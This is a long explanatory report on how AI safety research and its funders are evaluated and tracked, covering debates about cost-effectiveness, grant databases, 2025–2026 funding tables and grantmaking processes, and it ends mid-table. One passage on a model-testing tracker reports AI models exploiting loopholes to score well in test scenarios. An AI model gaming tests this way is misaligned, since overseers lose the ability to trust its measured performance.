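# Who evaluates AI safety research and its funders, and what the evidence of results shows

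## What does it mean to evaluate AI safety research, and why is it difficult?

AI safety research is technical and policy research that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. AI companies do some of it. Much of the rest happens in charities, universities and small independent groups, and a few philanthropic funders pay for most of that work. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Donors have little information about which of these projects do any good. In global health, donors can consult GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes estimates of how much good a donation does per dollar. AI safety has no equivalent, and several of the people best placed to create one have publicly explained why they haven't.

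They did so in reply to a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many of the field's funders and researchers write. In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi (2025) asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* whether anyone had published cost-effectiveness analyses of AI safety charities. He wanted even rough figures, such as an estimate that giving $10 million to some organisation would lower the risk of extinction from AI by 2035 by between 0.01% and 0.1%. He hoped to compare these figures with those for GiveWell's top charities. He knew of a review of the field by the pseudonymous forum writer Larks, but it contained no such figures and had stopped in 2021.

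Michael Dickens, who offered to build such models on commission, answered that nobody could reach a result like that with anything near GiveWell's rigour. He said a rough estimate was possible, but the modeller would have to make up the most uncertain inputs, readers would disagree about them, and changing them would change the answer radically. He still thought such estimates were underrated. He also wrote that nobody had tried to make one, but corrected himself when another commenter pointed to models that Nuño Sempere had made in 2021.

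Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had earlier worked at GiveWell, expected any estimate to become outdated. A line of technical research can go in and out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may lose much of its expected value in a single election. She also doubted that many small and mid-sized donors would act on the results. A comparison with GiveWell's charities would raise old philosophical disputes, such as how many beings will exist in the far future and how much they count. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought the only workable approach would be to state a worldview first and then estimate what an extra million dollars does if that worldview is right.

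Austin Chen, the founder of the funding platform Manifund, gave a less flattering explanation. He said that the field is small, opinions travel by word of mouth, and it takes a thick skin to publish criticism of people one knows. He thought Open Philanthropy and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had little incentive to publish their analyses because they would get their money either way and publishing could only expose them to criticism. A Longview employee had already said in the same thread that the organisation uses cost-effectiveness estimates when it advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, so some estimates exist privately. Dickens and Zabel explain why published figures would be weak and short-lived, but only Chen explains why funders don't publish the figures they already use. Chen has an interest in the matter, since Manifund appeals to some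 of the same donors.

He had also written that Manifund would soon publish some rudimentary results. When a reader asked about them in April 2026, Chen cited only one analysis, of people who make YouTube videos about AI safety, and said that Manifund had nothing else in preparation. He mentioned a newer project he advises, which *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) describes as a cross between GiveWell and Crunchbase, a database of companies. The plan includes public profiles of projects and recommendations from experienced reviewers, but not estimates of risk reduced per dollar.

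### From money to impact

A donation to AI safety research is meant to reduce risk through several steps. The money pays for a project, which produces outputs such as papers, software, courses and briefings. If an output changes what other people do, for example when a company adopts a method, that change is an outcome. If the outcome lowers the risk of serious harm from AI, that effect on the final goal is the impact. Grantmakers call the stated chain of steps from a project's work to its intended impact a theory of change.

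In July 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,937,000 to Stanford University for a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) to measure how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks. The computer scientist Percy Liang was to lead the work. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2024) lists the recipient, date, amount and purpose. Neither that page nor Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark* reports any results. Grant records of this sort are evidence only about funding.

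In August 2024 a Stanford team that included Liang released *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that fits the description. It consists of 40 tasks from professional "capture the flag" competitions, in which human security specialists try to outdo each other at solving hacking puzzles. The code and data are public, so an outsider can confirm that the output exists and a specialist can judge how good it is. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, gave it a first prize in a competition for safety benchmarks. The prize is still only evidence about the output. Neither grant page names Cybench, so even the link between the grants and the benchmark is an inference from the dates, the subject and Liang's name.

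There is some evidence for the next link too. According to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*, an article praising one of the school's own students, Anthropic and the American and British government AI safety institutes use Cybench. Adoption by a leading AI company is about as good an outcome as a test's makers could want, but it doesn't show what the users did with the scores. The test changed a decision if a worrying score led a company to add safeguards or hold back a model, but not if the company would have released the same model on the same day anyway.

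None of this evidence shows how much safer the world is because Cybench exists. To estimate that, an evaluator would need a model of how AI-assisted attacks happen and how often a test result prevents one. Some people do attempt estimates of this kind. *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (Eevee, 2023) asked Trazzi's question two years earlier, about the wider set of charities that try to protect the long-term future. Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants in this area, replied with two worked examples measured in microdooms. A microdoom is a reduction of one in a million in the probability of an AI catastrophe.

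His first example was a project to pass a law on the training of the most advanced AI systems. He put the chance of passage at 4% and the reduction in risk, if the law passed, at 1%:

0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or 400 microdooms.

The other was a year of research by an average participant in MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. He supposed that 3,000 person-years of work had so far solved 1% of the alignment problem (how to make an AI system pursue the goals people intend), and that a full solution would be half of what humanity needs:

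0.5 × 0.01 × 1/3,000, which he gave as 1.6 microdooms.

Larsen called both estimates terrible but defended them because they inform intuition and because ten hours' work on each would narrow the uncertainty a good deal. He also noted that a badly drafted law might be worth −5% where he had written 1%. With that value, his formula has the project causing 2,000 microdooms instead of averting 400. A commenter called CEvans was unsure what "half of what humanity needs" meant as a quantity, and thought such sums useful for clarifying one's own views but misleading for less informed donors. That seems right for these examples, since neither includes any observation of a project at work. A commenter on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* recalled that Holden Karnofsky, while still at GiveWell in 2011, argued against taking expected-value estimates literally even when they are unbiased.

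### Four obstacles

The harm that AI safety research aims to prevent is rare or has never happened, so evaluators can't track it the way they track deaths from malaria. For extinction, they have to rely on forecasts, which differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 people with strong forecasting records put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while 80 specialists put it at 3%. If a project's value scales with the risk it addresses, the same project is worth about eight times as much under the specialists' forecast. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* estimates that one new researcher is worth a few million dollars a year in GiveWell-equivalent donations, but its author warns that the result is very sensitive to unknown inputs.

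Jeff Kaufman, who works on the early detection of pandemics, objected in the 2023 discussion that this understates how much feedback the field can get. Nobody can get feedback on averting extinction, he argued, but projects have earlier steps that can be checked. His own team can test how well it identifies known pathogens in genetic sequencing data. CEvans conceded part of the point. Estimating how much that work lowers the risk of catastrophe still requires guessing how likely the next great pandemic is to come from a known pathogen and how much an early warning would help. Similarly, Cybench measures whether a model solves its tasks, but whether this leads to fewer attacks remains a guess.

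Results also take years. Manifund gives people called regrantors a budget to make grants on their own judgement, and in July 2023 they gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, which began with a concept for a game. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that the project later changed course and built open-source tools for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, and that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use them. A review of the game would soon have been out of date. Zabel mentioned a 2016 study of the kind GiveWell relies on that took eight years from start to publication. Health programmes can be evaluated this slowly because they can stay much the same for eight years, which AI safety projects rarely do. One participant in the 2023 discussion said that charity evaluators work best with established charities whose work is stable enough for a review to stay valid for a few years.

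A few projects may account for most of the value. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) set out the policy that follows from this belief, which is to fund many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few very large successes make up for the rest. He compared a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths with one that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. The expected value is the same, and he would have Open Philanthropy treat them as equally promising. They differ greatly for an evaluator, because a funder that makes ten independent grants of the second kind will see all ten fail about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), even if its judgement was sound. Karnofsky accepted that such a funder will often look overconfident and underinformed to outsiders, and that it should not expect to justify every decision fully in writing. Both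 concessions may be sensible, but they leave outsiders with much less evidence for telling a bold funder from a careless one.

Manifund uses the same reasoning to defend its own record in an appeal for donations. In August 2023 its regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund treats its early grant as if it were a stake in a company and calculates that the stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on regranting in total. The calculation measures a later funder's opinion of Timaeus. A very large grant is a sign that well-informed people expect a lot from the group, but it is again a measure of funding rather than of what the research achieved.

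Finally, nobody knows what would have happened without a given grant, which evaluators call the counterfactual. Manifund's regrantors gave $335,000 in late 2023 to Apollo Research, which went on to test models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Manifund ranks the grant as less exciting because Apollo already had $2 million from other funders. It is also unclear what the Cybench grant changed, since the benchmark came out the month after the award and the team had presumably begun well before the money was certain. The grant may have paid for later work, or for work that Stanford would have financed in some other way.

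Donors have to judge the counterfactual in advance, by estimating what their donation would add rather than what the organisation achieves on average with all its money. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* estimates this with an automated forecaster that searches the web. The forecaster gave a 43% chance that new materials from the AI Futures Project would be used in two official government settings. The chance rose to 47% with an additional $150,000 and to 52% with an additional $456,000. By these estimates, most of the chance of success does not depend on the donation. The forecasts also cover only whether a named outcome occurs, not what follows from it, and the forecaster had no contact with the applicants.

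A related worry is adverse selection. One commenter in 2023 guessed that at least the top fifth of organisations working on the long-term future would find funding whatever any evaluator wrote. If so, small donors mostly see projects that better-informed funders have turned down. *'GiveWell for AI Safety'*, which came out of a 20-hour attempt at Manifund to evaluate AI safety projects as GiveWell evaluates charities, treats this as a major concern of would-be donors. It also notes that a project without a grant from Open Philanthropy may never have applied for one. Large funders seldom publish their reasons, so a donor cannot easily tell whether they rejected a project or never considered it.

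### Who evaluates what

No single evaluator covers everything from funding to results. Some record who paid whom, and how much. Others compare charities for prospective donors, as Larks did until the work became what Larks called "somewhat painful", with little sign of how many readers it helped. A third group examines funds, which choose projects on donors' behalf. Eevee's question in 2023 began as a complaint about funds that make grants and say "just trust us". A fourth group studies what became of the projects and people supported by past grants or training programmes. *My guess for the most cost effective AI Safety projects* mentions calculations of this kind by the consultancy Arb Research for AI Safety Camp, a training programme.

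Most of these evaluators belong to the field they evaluate. Ozzie Gooen said in the 2023 discussion that people in the field are fairly friendly with one another and that it lacks candid evaluation. Another commenter, Emre Kaplan, gave what he called a cynical explanation. He said that charity evaluators exist to challenge how people already give, and that effective altruists have little wish to challenge giving in a field they built themselves.

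Bodies that grade AI companies or test AI models also publish safety scores, but these scores don't evaluate research. The best-known example of company grading is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the current edition, published in summer 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The evidence is mostly what companies disclose, and the institute cannot verify it. The institute is also not neutral, since one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Two indicators concern whether a company publishes safety research and whether it supports outside researchers, but they are used to judge the company, and a good mark does not establish that the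 research reduced any risk. Model testing is even less related to evaluating research. The start-up Gray Swan runs a Frontier Hazard Tracker with 17 benchmarks, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes to score well in 0.8% of test scenarios, against 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Someone who runs Cybench on a model likewise learns about the model, whereas evaluators of research have to judge whether it was worth paying Stanford to build such a test.

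## Who tracks the money, and how complete are the records?

Several large funders publish lists of their grants, so an outsider can add up much of what the field receives. The earliest totals were one-off estimates, each for a single year. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, put spending on AI safety in 2017 at about $9 million. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, used Open Philanthropy's grant list to estimate about $40 million for 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord estimated $10 million to $50 million for 2020.

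In 2023 a forum writer published a longer overview and updated it in January 2025. The writer added up the main funds' grants and subtracted Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund to avoid counting money twice. Open Philanthropy spent about $73 million on AI safety in 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose money then came mainly from the investor Jaan Tallinn, spent about $7 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund about $5 million. All other sources, from company research teams to individual donors, came to about $45 million for 2023, but most of that sum is based on guesses about how many people AI companies employ on safety.

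### The databases

The Donations List Website is an early attempt at a permanent record. It lists donations that individuals, foundations and other bodies have made public or agreed to share (Rice, *Donations List Website*). Development began in January 2017. Vipul Naik created the site and maintains it with some help from Rice. Weinberg and Austin (2023) put about 4,000 grants into one searchable website, *OpenBook*, using data that came mostly from Naik. They added recent grants from Open Philanthropy, SFF and EA Funds, which runs several funds for donors. They also removed some gifts by Bill and Melinda Gates and by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The comments on *OpenBook* explain that these gifts dominated the data but "weren't very EA", meaning not typical of effective altruism. Any total from OpenBook therefore depends partly on Weinberg and Austin's judgment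 of who belongs to the effective altruism movement.

Foerster (2026) designed *EA Grants Database* to need as little upkeep as possible. The site copies only what funders already publish, and a script refreshes it in seconds. Commenters soon found two faults, which Foerster fixed. The database had no Coefficient Giving grants after September, although the funder's own site listed newer ones, and the smallest grants it listed looked like errors in reading the data.

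Longterm Wiki, which lists 2,625 grants by Coefficient Giving, uses an AI model to compare its claims with their sources. Its page *Coefficient Giving* claims that the funder gave $336 million to AI safety from 2017 to 2024. The model marked this claim as confirmed, with 95% confidence, because a forum analysis contained the same number, which shows only that the wiki copied its source correctly. The wording matches the overview of 2023, which originally had $307 million. An increase of $29 million is hard to reconcile with Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), which puts the funder's commitments at $168 million in 2024 alone. Either the forum writer defined AI safety much more narrowly or the total doesn't run to the end of 2024. According to Longterm Wiki, its active maintenance stopped in May 2026.

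Trace, which Manifund launched in August 2026, is larger. *Announcing Trace* reported that it covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding, in over 4,500 grants from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients. By 1 November, it had grown to $3.5 billion and more than 4,900 grants, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Donors may have given some of the extra $700 million before August, since Manifund also adds older grants as it finds them.

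Manifund lists 23 active sources for Trace, with the date each was last updated. They include funders' own lists, American tax filings, an archived copy of the FTX Future Fund's website and recipients' announcements. Software regularly collects most of this data, and users can submit corrections. Manifund aims to be comprehensive only about AI safety, but Trace also includes many grants for animal welfare and other causes because Coefficient Giving and EA Funds publish these alongside their AI safety grants. An AI model assigns most of the cause labels, and Manifund warns that some may be wrong. If a funder publishes no grants, Manifund enters its best guess and marks it as an estimate.

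Trace also includes records from Naik's site. At his request, Manifund warns that this data is preliminary and not fully vetted. An error in his data can spread to both OpenBook and Trace, so agreement between these databases is weak evidence that a figure is right.

The funders' own lists have gaps too. *EA Funds has a Public Grants Database* (calebp, 2022) announced that the database would give the fund, project, recipient and amount for every public grant. For the Long-Term Future Fund, which EA Funds has since closed, the database holds 700 grants worth $30.6 million. EA Funds' own payout chart has 823 grants worth $35.5 million, so about 15% of the grants and 14% of the money are missing from the database. The gap varies by year, and Manifund found none for 2025, for which both sources show 20 grants worth $1,156,340.

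### Giving in 2025 and 2026

The bulletin is a digest for people who want to raise money, give it or work in grantmaking. For funders that support several causes, Manifund's rule is to count only their AI safety funding. The table below shows the amounts in the 1 November 2026 version, in millions of dollars, and the last column gives Manifund's basis for its expectation.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
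|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | a post by a senior staff member |
| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 | estimate from the foundation's stated plans |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | a target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 | its stated maximum for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation, which pools money from over a dozen donors | no figure | 100 | a job advertisement |
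| SFF | 35 | 64 | the results of its main 2026 round |
| Lightcone Commons, a new platform modelled on SFF | 0 | 45 | its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about 15 | 40 | private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 | estimate, with no published total |
| BlueDot Impact, a training organisation | 0 | 11 | ten months of grants, extended to a year |
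| GTR AI Safety Fund, based in Berlin | no figure | about 10 | a €50 million pledge over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | ten months of donations, extended to a year |
| Transformative AI Fund, formerly the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 | money its predecessor had left |

The rows in Manifund's table add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Manifund is one of the funders listed, but it gives a source or a reason for most of its figures, so readers can check many of them.

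Much of the growth is still only planned. In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, its programme on AI safety and related risks, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them. Manifund cites a September press report that the foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and had paid out nearly $200 million. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund believes this did not happen, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website.

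Manifund has lowered its estimate of Longview's 2026 giving from $350 million to $200 million. It calculated the first figure, which appeared in an earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, by doubling the rise in Longview's published cumulative total between the end of 2025 and June. The current figure comes from the hiring page.

Funders' own predictions have been too low as well as too high. In March, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically this year. Six months later, Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and field-building, almost three times as much as in 2025. SFF expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its main round but recommended $63.13 million. The 2026 column is good evidence that giving is rising steeply, but it doesn't reliably show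 how much any one funder will have paid by December.

### Three totals for one funder

The largest funding figure for 2025, Coefficient Giving's, is uncertain by tens of millions of dollars, even though Coefficient Giving publishes a separate grant list for each of its funds. Manifund counted 189 grants worth $324.3 million in the 2025 list of the Navigating Transformative AI Fund. It added 43 grants worth $85.0 million from the GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund, for a total of $409.3 million. Coefficient Giving itself says it committed $351 million in 2025 across technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and building up organisations).

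These figures cover different sets of grants. Coefficient Giving also funds AI policy and governance work, which its description of the $351 million does not mention. The Navigating Transformative AI list includes some of this work. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* reproduces an entry from the list for a grant to a research nonprofit, and part of that grant pays for a governance team. The list can also leave out field-building. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* records a grant of about $1 million to a programme that trains engineers for alignment work, and the funder filed that grant under capacity building for global catastrophic risks. Manifund's total includes grants that the AI list leaves out, but it also counts every dollar in the GCR Opportunities list as AI safety money.

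The two lists and the funder's own total must use different definitions. Together, the lists exceed the $351 million total by $58.3 million, so at least that much of the listed money is outside the total. At least $26.7 million of the total is also missing from the Navigating Transformative AI list. Manifund takes this second gap as a sign that the public database understates Coefficient Giving's AI grants. It may, but published field-building grants in the GCR Opportunities list could account for the whole $26.7 million.

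For research specifically, a more useful figure is the $157 million that Coefficient Giving says it granted for technical AI safety in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. That is 45% of the $351 million. According to the letter, the $157 million went to more than 200 grants, but the whole Navigating Transformative AI list has only 189 entries for the year. Some of the missing grants may be in other lists or unpublished, and the funder sometimes combines similar grants into one entry.

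Grant dates also complicate yearly totals. FAR.AI's grant of $28,675,000 covers three years, but the record lists all of it under September 2025. If FAR.AI spends the money evenly, it will use only about $9.6 million a year. Dates and categories can also change after publication. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the GCR Opportunities Fund's 2025 total fell from $97.0 million to about $85 million, which Manifund attributes to the funder moving grants to another year or category. Adding up the two lists in mid-September would therefore have given a total about $12 million higher than Manifund's in October.

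Committed money may also never be paid out. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that only $108 million is guaranteed to the research group. The other $52 million depends on how well its hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. A database that records $160 million on the day of approval lists the maximum commitment correctly but may overstate what Resolution receives.

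Coefficient Giving deliberately leaves some grants out of its public databases. Its *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says that the databases contain the "vast majority" of its grants and that new ones usually appear within a few months, with exceptions where publicity could endanger recipients or make their work much less effective. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, an older statement of the policy, gave the example of contentious political work, where opponents could use the information to prepare. Grants for political advocacy are therefore probably more likely to be missing than grants for laboratories, so the published lists may overstate the share of money that goes to research.

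Publication delays affect the 2026 figures much more. By 1 November the Navigating Transformative AI Fund listed 75 grants for the year, worth $240.6 million. Manifund could not find three grants in the database: the $160 million for Resolution; more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical research group; and $10 million for a new institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. Together, these are worth about as much as all 75 listed grants. Coefficient Giving says it committed $352 million in August alone, more than the combined total of the two funds' 2026 lists. The funder approved the missing grants in 2026, so they don't help to explain the 2025 totals, but they show why a count of recent grants is nearly always too low.

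Of the three totals, $351 million is probably the best for technical safety, security and field-building in 2025, because the funder knows about its unpublished grants and what each grant was for. Outsiders can't check that figure, though they can check the $409.3 million grant by grant. Using $351 million in Manifund's table would reduce the sum for 2025 from $566 million to about $508 million.

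### Double counting and lump estimates

Adding up several funders' totals can also count the same money twice, because some funders give to each other or through each other. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors for urgent projects, made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund's platform. That money is in both funders' rows of the table and makes up about 30% of Manifund's total.

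The same money can also count in two different years. Coefficient Giving made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact in 2025, and BlueDot began to make grants at scale in 2026. Any of that money that BlueDot passes on will count as Coefficient Giving's in 2025 and again as BlueDot's. Similarly, about $2 million of the Long-Term Future Fund's last money went into the first round of Lightcone Commons, so the table counts it under both Lightcone Commons and the fund's successor.

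Manifund acknowledges the overlap and says it shouldn't change the overall picture much. Even if Coefficient Giving had paid for all of BlueDot's expected $11 million, these three overlaps would come to only about $16 million in 2026, or 1% of the total. A larger overlap is possible because Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, is also paying for $29.03 million of SFF's main round. But SFF names him as a funder in his own right, so the money is probably separate from Coefficient Giving's budget.

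Trace's total for the Tactical Opportunities Fund is also mostly a lump estimate. The fund publishes no annual totals and no full list of grants. It says only that it has raised more than $30 million and made more than 150 grants. Trace estimates that the fund gave $15 million in 2025, $25 million in 2026 and $47 million since it began, but individual grants make up only about $4.2 million (9%) of the $47 million. The fund's Manifund account has $4.5 million in grants for 2025 and 2026, so Trace has little detail on grants made outside Manifund's own platform.

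For 2026, the bulletin lists $40 million for the same fund, based on private communications, while Trace lists $25 million. Manifund produces both. Including an estimate gives a better idea of the field's size than leaving the fund out, which would certainly be wrong, but it doesn't show which projects the fund chose.

### How much of SFF's money went to AI?

SFF publishes its grants but also supports causes other than AI safety, so its grants help show what trackers count as AI safety. Several recommenders assign values to its applicants, and an algorithm combines these valuations. In 2025 they recommended 88 grants totalling $34.33 million. A forum writer counted 89 recipient organisations and sorted them by cause.

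The writer looked briefly at each organisation's website, considered only its work from the past two years and assigned it to one or two causes. The minimum for a cause counted only grants to organisations that clearly worked mainly or entirely on it. The maximum also counted the full grant to every organisation assigned to both that cause and another. The best guess was the average of the minimum and maximum.

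| Cause | Minimum | Maximum | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28.2 million | $30.6 million | $29.4 million |
| Biosecurity | $2.3 million | $2.9 million | $2.6 million |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $0.03 million | $0.3 million | $0.2 million |
| Various | $1.3 million | $2.9 million | $2.1 million |

The best guess is that 86% of the money went to AI, and the minimum estimate is 82%. The writer said they were not an expert on most of the recipients' work but would be extremely surprised if corrections changed any share by more than a few percent. That confidence seems reasonable for the AI share, since the range is narrow. However, the method relies on websites that describe an organisation's work in general, while a grant may pay for one project. The "AI" category also includes policy and advocacy, so the share that went to research must be smaller, but the breakdown doesn't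 show how much smaller.

In the bulletin, Manifund counts SFF's entire $35 million as AI safety money, which is inconsistent with its rule for funders with several causes. The forum writer's estimate implies that this is over $5 million too much. The $100 million listed for Macroscopic in 2026 has the same problem, because it is the organisation's ceiling for all its giving, which also covers animal welfare and work on reason and democracy.

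### Spending outside the totals

Many safety researchers work for AI companies, and donation trackers don't record their salaries. The 2023 overview estimated this spending for Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and the start-up Conjecture. The writer guessed the size of each safety team, multiplied it by the typical salary, and doubled the result to allow for taxes, benefits, offices and computing. For Anthropic, the writer estimated a team of 10 to 40 people and spending of $6.2 million to $32 million a year. The central estimate for the four companies combined was $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

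The estimate doubles wages to approximate total spending, based on the accounts of two nonprofits whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages. The writer expected the result to be too low, because a company like OpenAI spends much more on computing than a nonprofit does. The estimate also can't be used for 2025 or 2026, because it assumes that Anthropic has 164 employees. The trackers have no newer figure. Without one, nobody can say whether philanthropy pays for most AI safety research or only for most of the research done outside companies.

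Companies' contributions to outsiders are easier to find. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 recipients from a fund that the industry body set up in 2023. Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, committed $5 million in September 2026. In October the chip maker NVIDIA promised British researchers computing power, which it valued at $250 million over five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents. Manifund mentions all three but leaves them out of the table. Spread evenly, NVIDIA's contribution would be worth $50 million a year, more than SFF recommended in all of 2025, but the valuation is NVIDIA's own and computing power cannot pay salaries.

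The bulletin's table also leaves out government programmes, although Trace includes one of the main ones. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. The total has since reached £27 million, and the institute has announced the first 60 awards. The money comes from governments, companies and foundations, including Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund. Adding all £27 million to the table would count some of it twice, and nobody has published how much each backer gave. An earlier American programme also combined government and foundation money. The National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research in 2023 and 2024, of which Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million. A newer American programme, AI Forge, offers the country's universities awards of about $1.5 million each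 for research on subjects such as interpretability and control.

University research that governments pay for through ordinary science budgets is even harder to count. The 2023 overview put academic spending between $220,000 a year, counting only academics with ties to effective altruism, and $64 million, counting others as well. The writer settled on about $1 million as a conservative guess. The range is wide almost entirely because it depends on which academics are counted, so better accounting by universities wouldn't narrow it much.

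Private gifts may never appear in any record. Inside Philanthropy points out that when donors give through limited liability companies or donor-advised funds (accounts at a charity from which donors recommend grants), they can publish an impressive grants database and no one can tell whether it is complete. Longview directed over $60 million of donors' money to AI safety in 2025, but the bulletin does not give the number of grants. Lightcone Commons at first listed two anonymous donors, who gave at least $3 million and $2 million, and later removed them from its public list of funders.

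Even a public pledge may not show how much money will go to safety research. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced $100 million through 2031 for work on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, after $10 million in exploratory grants. Manifund's table does not include this pledge. An equal split across the three subjects and five years would give AI about $7 million a year, but there is no way to tell how much of that would pay for safety research until the foundation names the recipients.

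## How do the main funders judge applicants?

Most philanthropic money for AI safety goes to projects that funders found themselves. Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research. According to Manifund, Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic do the same, and Macroscopic doesn't respond to most of the proposals it receives. Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, and the OpenAI Foundation offers no way to apply for AI safety money. These five funders account for about 89% of the giving that Manifund expects in 2026. A project usually gets money from them only if their staff notice it, and outsiders can't tell which projects the staff never noticed.

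### Coefficient Giving's internal write-ups

Coefficient Giving invites applications for some kinds of work. It promises decisions within three months on capacity-building projects such as training programmes and coworking spaces. In September 2026 it also launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new AI safety organisations. Funding ranges from $200,000 for a first attempt to more than $200 million for an organisation ready to grow.

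When a project looks promising, a staff member investigates it and writes an internal case for and against the grant, sometimes with forecasts of what the project will achieve. Coefficient Giving doesn't normally publish this document. For example, readers can't learn from the public entry for Stanford's cyberattack benchmark why Open Philanthropy preferred that project to others or what doubts its staff had.

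Open Philanthropy published general criteria for its AI governance grants. Staff considered whether the applicant's theory of change justified the planned activities, whether the budget was cost-effective and whether the grant was the right size for the fund. They also looked at the applicant's track record, strategic judgement and awareness of risks. Open Philanthropy said it weighed these points "holistically", so applicants didn't know how much each one counted.

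Rejected applicants sometimes learn more. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied in Washington for AI safety laws, published its rejection letter from Open Philanthropy in 2025. Open Philanthropy wrote that it thought highly of CAIP's policy ideas and that the group's lobbying record was better than staff had first believed. But it doubted CAIP's political skills. It concluded that the group's counterfactual impact did not clear an "especially high bar" for lobbying organisations of its legal type, for which money is scarce partly because donations to them get less favourable tax treatment. Open Philanthropy explained its decision in the letter, but it gave no scores and did not compare CAIP with the groups it funded.

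Coefficient Giving has tried to limit its financial interest in such decisions. It sometimes invests in AI and biosecurity companies, and in October 2026 it said that by default the shares go to the Against Malaria Foundation, not to itself or Good Ventures, the foundation of its main donors. Coefficient Giving therefore doesn't profit if the AI policies it funds make those companies more valuable.

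### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) leaves most of the judging to people outside its staff. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka created its method, the S-process, in which the "S" stands for "simulation". *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations* describes a basic version in which six recommenders read the applications and meet several times with the funders, who make the final decisions.

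About 40 people, called speculators, each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants, and a grant from any one of them guarantees the applicant a place in the next round. SFF says that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had such a grant, as Manifund notes, so applicants without one rarely reach the recommenders.

For each applicant, a recommender then estimates how much good the first dollar would do, how much each further dollar would add, and when more money would stop being useful. These estimates form a curve, which SFF calls a marginal value function. Software turns the curves into grants (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The recommenders take turns, and on each turn the software assigns some money to the applicant that the recommender values most at that point. The recommenders look at the resulting table of grants, vote on which applicants to discuss,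 and revise their curves after the discussion. The software then recalculates the table. The curves become final at the end of the last meeting.

Funders draw curves too, but for the recommenders. A funder's curve shows how much the funder values letting a particular recommender direct each additional dollar, which determines that recommender's influence. Funders can still adjust the final amounts and make grants that the process did not recommend.

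An invented example shows how this differs from taking an average. A funder has $1 million and trusts two recommenders, Ada and Ben, equally. A laboratory, a policy group and an unusual theory project have applied. For simplicity, the funder gives money in blocks of $250,000, and no applicant can use more than two. Ada and Ben rate the value of each block from 0 to 10.

| Applicant and block | Ada | Ben | Average |
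|---|---|---|---|
| Theory project, first block | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Theory project, second block | 4 | 0 | 2 |
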